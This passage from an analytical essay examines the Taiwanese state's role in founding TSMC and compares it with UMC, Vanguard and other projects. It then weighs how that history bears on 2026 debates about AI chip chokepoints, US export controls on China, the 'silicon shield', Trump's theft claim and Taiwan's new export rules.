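Leadership was "big" only if nobody else would have made the investment, and the evidence on that question is unusually good. Intel and Texas Instruments, which knew both the industry and Chang, turned him down. Taiwan's richest industrialist had the money but held back. Even Philips joined a project for which the state was providing a working plant, a trained staff and the largest share of the cash. No private investor offered to build a foundry in Taiwan on its own, so TSMC would almost certainly not have existed in 1987 without the government.

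The state could not have done it alone either, and Yu's insistence on a foreign partner suggests that he knew this. If Philips had also refused, the government would apparently have dropped the plan. Philips brought technology as well as money, and it had a reason to keep helping because its stake gave it access to a supply of wafers. Chang, whom the state recruited, had trained at American companies, and his experience was just as hard to replace. At Texas Instruments in the late 1950s he had run a production line making transistors that IBM had designed, which was foundry work before the term existed. He concluded from that job that customer service decided success, and at TSMC he judged factory managers by how many complaints their customers made.

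The opposing argument is that a foundry would have appeared somewhere anyway. Japanese companies were already making chips for the first fabless firms, and Chang says that if he had become chief executive of Texas Instruments, he would have started the same business there. That claim is easy to make in hindsight, and Texas Instruments turned down the chance to invest in TSMC. Still, fabs were getting more expensive everywhere, and more chip designers wanted to avoid the expense. The state's effect on where the first pure-play foundry was built is much clearer than its effect on whether one was built at all.

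### What happened after 1987

For about four years it was "touch and go" for TSMC, in Chang's words. The company lost money in 1987 and again in 1990, and most of its business came from chips that larger chipmakers chose not to make themselves. Fabless firms began to multiply around 1991. TSMC had earned some trust by then, and it grew quickly with them. Neither the government nor Chang had known this would happen, and Chang says he had "only hoped for it".

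From then on the company paid for its own growth, and Chang says it put all its profits into new capacity. In 2016 TSMC spent $10.2 billion on plant and equipment, about seventy times the $145 million it started with, before allowing for inflation. Meanwhile, public support for ITRI, the institute behind TSMC, was shrinking. Legislators halved the institute's budget in 1994, the year TSMC listed its shares in Taipei, after critics complained that ITRI was spending public money on mature industries, according to work by Douglas Fuller that the National Academies cite.

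UMC's history is another reason to separate TSMC's founding from its later success. Both companies came out of ITRI with government shareholders, and UMC started seven years earlier. But UMC made its own products, and its competitors would not trust it to make theirs. Tsao says he tried to turn UMC into a design company that used TSMC's fabs, and that TSMC accepted other Taiwanese customers but refused UMC. In 1995 he persuaded about a dozen design houses, all TSMC customers, to invest in three new foundries alongside UMC. By 2000 he had merged these foundries into UMC and spun off its design teams as independent companies, including MediaTek and Novatek.

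Chang thought such joint ventures were a mistake. A customer that owned 20 percent of a fab could expect 20 percent of its output, but a fast-growing firm like Nvidia might need five times as many wafers within a year. TSMC kept control of its capacity and moved it between customers as their orders changed. Tsao blames UMC's lag on the eight years it lost and on long-term contracts that TSMC pressed on his partners, which he suspects were illegal. In the last quarter of 2024, according to Wu, TSMC had 67.1 percent of the world's foundry revenue and UMC 4.7 percent. Their common origin in state policy cannot explain a gap that wide. Part of it may come from the better terms TSMC got on its first plant, but most of it comes from the choice of business and how the two companies ran it.

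Even TSMC's lead in technology came late. Wu dates it to 2018, when the company began mass production of a new generation of chips ahead of Intel. Tuan Hsiao-chin, whom Wu interviewed in 2021, attributed the lead more to Intel's mistakes than to anything TSMC did, and also mentioned luck.

### Cars, biotechnology and memory chips

People who cite TSMC as proof of what industrial policy can do rarely mention the many other projects the Taiwanese state backed. By the end of 2005, the Executive Yuan Development Fund had invested directly in 74 companies, including TSMC, according to its *2005 Annual Report*.

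Taiwan protected its car makers more than its chip makers, and for longer. In 1984 the government reversed much of its car policy. It proposed lower tariffs and weaker rules on local content, and allowed foreigners to own all of a plant that produced only for export. It encouraged the existing assemblers to merge or close but, unlike Korea's government, did not force them to. They responded by strengthening their ties with Nissan, Toyota and Mitsubishi. Trade barriers meant that a weak car maker could survive on domestic buyers. TSMC had nine American customers by mid-1988, including Intel and Texas Instruments, and no tariff could have kept them if its chips had been bad. This fits Wade's view that exposure to foreign competition makes state assistance work.

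Biotechnology fits his argument less well, because the government took the same kind of expert advice and used similar tools there, but got only modest results. In 2005 the Development Fund held stakes in twelve biotechnology companies, which had cost it NT$1.6 billion, and in three semiconductor companies, which had cost it NT$5.5 billion. It may have spread too little money across too many biotechnology companies. The chip project had also begun with a proven process that RCA was willing to teach, and there may have been nothing comparable to buy in biotechnology.

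The closest comparison is Vanguard International Semiconductor, a maker of memory chips. Like TSMC, it had the Development Fund as a shareholder, Chang as chairman, and access to the same pool of engineers. It lost NT$5 billion in 1998 and left the memory business in 2000. Chang explains much of his strategy by the experience curve, the tendency of costs to fall as a company's total output grows. TSMC was the first on that curve in foundry work, but Samsung was already far ahead in memory, and Vanguard could not catch up even with public money and good management.

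Private investors did eventually pay for a fab. In May 1989 the computer maker Acer and Texas Instruments announced a joint venture to make memory chips, with an initial investment of $250 million, more than any estimate of what TSMC started with. Acer had been unable to fill its orders during a chip shortage the year before, while competitors that made their own chips had suffered less. Wade calls this the first largely private initiative of its kind. The venture suggests that Taiwan would have had large fabs by the early 1990s even without TSMC, although it could draw on engineers whom the state had been training since 1976. But Acer wanted memory chips for its own computers, a need it could already measure. TSMC was to be a foundry for customers who did not yet exist, and in Taiwan only the government had been willing to put up the largest share of the money for it.

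## What the history is used to argue about AI chips

TSMC makes more than half of the world's chips and more than 90 percent of the advanced ones, according to *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026). The China analyst Eyck Freymann told UALR Public Radio (2026) that Taiwan makes 99 percent of the Nvidia processors used to train the next generation of leading AI models. These figures are loose because people define "advanced" differently.

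TSMC has begun making wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell processors in Arizona. But David Feith, a former White House security official, points out in *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) that the wafers still have to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Advanced packaging mounts the processor next to stacks of fast memory, with wiring dense enough to move data quickly between them.

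People use TSMC's history to argue that other governments can build a rival, that China will overcome export controls, that the world's need for chips protects Taiwan, and that Taiwan took an American industry.

### Who controls the chokepoint

A step in a supply chain is a chokepoint if it has few suppliers, customers could not switch to a substitute in time, and someone can deny access to it. The first two conditions are enough to make customers vulnerable to an earthquake or a war. The third lets a government use that vulnerability against them.

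*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how chokepoints form and which states can use them. Companies looking for efficiency gather around a few hubs, and each new user makes a hub harder to leave. To exploit a hub, a state needs authority over it, as well as laws and agencies that let it act. If several states share the hubs, they may have to act together. The United States and its allies could cut a country's banks off from SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks. The United States could collect information from American internet companies, but it had no legal means of shutting other countries out of the internet. The paper studies finance and the internet in detail and mentions supply chains only in passing, but its conditions fit chips well.

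Taiwan's fabs clearly meet the first two conditions for a chokepoint. Control over access is more widely spread, because TSMC can't work without foreign suppliers. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) lists the main suppliers.

| Step | Main suppliers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Mostly the United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
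| Light sources and optics for those machines | TRUMPF, Zeiss | Germany |
| Specialty chemicals | Several firms | Japan |
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC | Taiwan |

The United States has used its position most, and it has more developed laws than Taiwan for denying access to chips made in Taiwan. Its Foreign Direct Product Rule applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology, and in 2020 Washington used it to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Taiwan still did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime in mid-2026, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align with US* (2026).

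### Building a rival

Taiwan's government created TSMC, but the company mostly earned and paid for its later dominance itself. This weakens the argument that another government should be able to create a competitor because Taiwan's methods are well known.

Asterisk argues for copying ITRI by starting close to what local firms can already do, training people for industry and keeping the support of existing firms. France's Plan Calcul, which tried to create a competitor to IBM at around the time Taiwan founded ITRI, started with the most advanced technology and failed. ITRI aimed for 15 percent of its staff to leave each year, and by the late 1990s about 40 percent of managers at firms in the Hsinchu park had worked at ITRI.

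Some of this would be hard to repeat. Graduates could do their military service by working at ITRI for at least four years, which brought in about 400 top engineering graduates a year. According to Asterisk, ITRI also needed an electronics industry that was large enough to defend it politically but too poor to do without its help. The American chip industry is large, but it is rich enough to do its own research.

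American policy has so far relied on existing companies. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside more than $50 billion for fabs in the United States, where TSMC, Samsung and Intel are building. In August 2025 the government also took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, largely by converting grants it had already promised. Taiwan's Development Fund, by contrast, took nearly half of TSMC at its founding, in a business the state's adviser had chosen. Intel already had a strategy and construction plans, so in Wade's terms the American stake is closer to following the market than to leading it.

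A new rival would also have to take customers from a leader with decades of practice, a problem TSMC did not face. Taiwan entered the industry with a process RCA was glad to sell, and then a business model nobody else had adopted. A newcomer today would also need far more money. The Italian research institute IAI puts the price of one EUV machine at up to 250 million, more than the $145 million TSMC started with, before adjusting for inflation.

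TSMC also started well behind Intel, as supporters of copying Taiwan can point out in reply, but it did not have to beat Intel at Intel's own business. When Taiwan challenged an established leader in memory chips, through Vanguard, it lost. The history gives a government more reason to look for a business that has no leader yet than to build a second TSMC.

Washington's other option is to bring TSMC to America. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) cites a report that the company is investing $250 billion in ten American plants, about five times the $50 billion in the CHIPS Act. The US Commerce Department's January 2026 outline of a trade deal with Taiwan also called for industrial parks in the United States, an idea close to the Hsinchu model.

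President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Sherry Hsiao cites shortages of labour and water and doubts that the American plants will be ready soon enough to matter much to the AI race. Moving the fabs would also not move the whole industry, since Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system alone relies on 150 partners in Taiwan. Even if the plants succeed, the world will still depend just as much on TSMC, though less on Taiwan.

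### China and the export controls

Since 2022 the United States has required companies to get a license before selling advanced AI chips to China. Critics of the controls can point out that Taiwan's government built a chip industry from a poor starting position. China has far more money than Taiwan had and a huge home market, and the controls give it a strong reason to replace foreign suppliers. On this view, the controls will only delay China for a few years.

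China has not caught up so far. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI used satellite images and public documents to study Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. They attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency to the export controls.

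China is short of chips to put in its data centres, but neither buildings nor electricity seems to be the main constraint. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States. This includes data centres that do no AI work.

Estimates of that shortage vary widely. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output, which implies that Huawei's output is less than a two-hundredth of Nvidia's. The estimates may count different things, but both analyses conclude that Huawei is unlikely to catch up.

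A longer forecast by Epoch AI helps explain why. AI processors need a special kind of fast memory, and in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei can use. Chinese memory production should reduce that to 11 times by 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine. When the two ratios are multiplied, the gap in total computing power would narrow only by about half. Huawei also remains limited to 5 to 7 nanometre-class manufacturing processes, several years behind TSMC's.

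Taiwan's history is a poor guide to China's prospects because Taiwan learned from willing foreign partners, first RCA and later Philips. China's chipmakers can't buy ASML's EUV machines, and Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have a working version before 2030. China may still succeed, but it would have to develop its own machines, which Taiwan never had to do.

Demand is the first of two better reasons to doubt that the controls will last. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet orders at home. The unmet orders are a sign of scarcity, but they also give Huawei a captive market. Its profits there are protected, much like the profits that Wade thinks drew investment into Taiwan's chosen industries.

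The second is American policy. Washington lifted limits on chip design software in July 2025 and relaxed its rules for Nvidia's H200 processor in January 2026. It has since cleared sales of the H200 to about ten Chinese companies. *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself before 2028 or 2029. If that is right, a change in American policy could give China more computing power in a year than its own industry could in two or three.

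The controls have also had less effect on AI models than on chips. Hsiao notes that most observers measure America's lead in months, and that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, narrowed it. China can partly make up for scarce chips with better methods, and American companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the output of another developer's model. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports the claim that the controls hold back Chinese hardware much more strongly than the claim that they keep Chinese AI far behind.

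### The silicon shield

The "silicon shield" is the idea that the prospect of losing Taiwan's chip production deters China from attacking, because the loss would badly hurt both China and the United States. The idea combines two possible deterrents: China's own need for the chips, and its expectation that the United States would fight for them.

Pham and Scholten think the usual version is wrong about the first mechanism. They argue that if TSMC could run on Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have a reason to invade, since it could seize the fabs and use them. In their view, Taiwan is protected because the fabs would be useless without foreign machines, software and chemicals. They call this arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation of interlocked shields. Kumar adds that ASML reportedly builds a "kill switch" into its EUV machines so that it can disable them remotely.

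Their article draws on an academic study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026). The study uses qualitative comparative analysis, recording which conditions were present in each international crisis and looking for combinations that go with escalation or its absence. It finds that trade through complex production chains tends to keep the peace better than ordinary trade. A separate case study applies the argument to Taiwan's chips.

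This is useful evidence about trade in general, but it can't settle the case of Taiwan. The sample covers only states already in a dispute, so it can't show how many disputes trade prevented or started. No earlier crisis involved a product as important and as concentrated as today's AI chips. Pham and Scholten accept that their mechanism does not rule out war, and say it works best against a full invasion, although they think it could help against lesser forms of pressure.

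Those lesser forms matter because China may not need to invade. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a strategy of surrounding Taiwan with growing military operations while weakening its will to resist through propaganda and legal pressure. A kill switch would be of little use if Taiwan's government gave in and foreign suppliers had no clear moment to cut Taiwan off.

A deeper problem is that China's leaders may not weigh the economic costs at all. Hsiao argues that Beijing's wish to absorb Taiwan does not depend on any economic benefit. She also reports that Chinese regulators are considering barring companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. This suggests that China is not after the fabs, but it also means China would lose less if they stopped. American export controls reduce that loss further, because they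 keep China from buying the best chips.

AI has probably strengthened the other mechanism, because the United States now has more to lose. Goldstein warns that TSMC's American investments could draw the United States into a war with a nuclear power over interests that matter little to most Americans. Pham and Scholten fear instead that the United States will be less willing to defend Taiwan if it makes enough chips at home. They accept a TSMC fab in Arizona as a sensible hedge but oppose moving the entire supply chain to the United States. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger.

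Some strategists have proposed openly threatening to destroy the fabs. Kumar writes that a US Army journal advocated bombing TSMC's plants if China invaded. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, objects to Kumar's description of what seems to be the same proposal. He says the United States was never meant to act alone, but to support Taiwan's leaders, who would announce in advance that they would not let the industry fall into an enemy's hands. Either way, the threat is credible only if Taiwan would destroy its most valuable industry.

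TSMC's founders probably did not plan a silicon shield. The reasons they gave were about industry. A shield also requires the world to depend on Taiwan's chips, and in 1987 TSMC was still short of customers. Liu (2026) writes in *Beyond the Silicon Shield* that chips moved to the centre of debates about Taiwan's security only in the past decade. The shield seems to be a later interpretation of an economic policy.

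### The charge of theft

President Trump has claimed that "Taiwan stole our chip industry". American companies once led the world in making chips, and TSMC does now, but the claim is true only if Taiwan also took the industry wrongfully.

RCA chose to license its technology for a fee, and Intel, Texas Instruments and later Nvidia chose to buy from TSMC. At the forum Fan covered, Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, said Trump's claim was factually inaccurate. He said trade data showed that American companies had consistently treated Taiwan as a trustworthy partner.

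A fairer complaint would be about subsidies, which may be unfair to competitors but aren't theft. American chipmakers had to compete with a company that Taiwan's government had helped fund, and some American workers may have lost jobs as a result. But American chip designers gained a useful supplier, and the United States kept the design side of the business.

There is one real case of theft, but it involved UMC and memory chips. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company, adopted designs belonging to the American firm Micron. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, while a court acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024. The theft happened decades after American companies began sending production to Taiwan, so it can't explain how the industry moved there. Taiwan now has its own secrets to protect, and in April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced an engineer from the Japanese toolmaker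 Tokyo Electron to ten years in prison for stealing TSMC's data.

Some people now accuse the United States of "hollowing out" Taiwan's industry through the Arizona plants. Miller rejects this as well, because Taiwan's chip industry is doing better than ever.

### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan's government no longer pays for TSMC's growth, but it still influences where the company builds and who can buy its chips. In late 2025 officials described a rule under which a chipmaker's overseas fabs must stay at least two generations behind its newest process at home. Such a rule keeps the most valuable production on the island, as believers in the silicon shield want. It also limits how far Arizona's fabs can replace Taiwan's, whatever share of total production Trump secures.

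The government has been more hesitant about restricting sales. It added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to its export blacklist in 2025, but when it restricted chip exports to South Africa that year in a dispute over the location of Taiwan's de facto embassy there, it reversed the decision two days later. Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to use semiconductors as a weapon, though it would respond if others harmed its interests.

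In May 2026 Taiwan made its first known detentions of suspected AI chip smugglers. It had to charge them with falsifying documents because the exports themselves were not a crime. By June officials were considering controls on sales to all customers in China, probably covering chips above a certain level of processing power.

The plan became firmer in October. Smugglers of advanced chips and AI servers would face up to five years in prison and a fine of about $92,500, according to *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* in Tom's Hardware. Economics minister Kung Ming-hsin said some of the controls would match American ones because of commitments in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade. In that deal, signed earlier in the year, the United States cut its tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15 percent in return for investment in American technology and other concessions.

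Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that in early November the economics ministry was planning to align Taiwan's rules with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule. This would give Taiwan the legal power over its chokepoint that it had lacked, but Taiwan would use it largely on terms negotiated with Washington.
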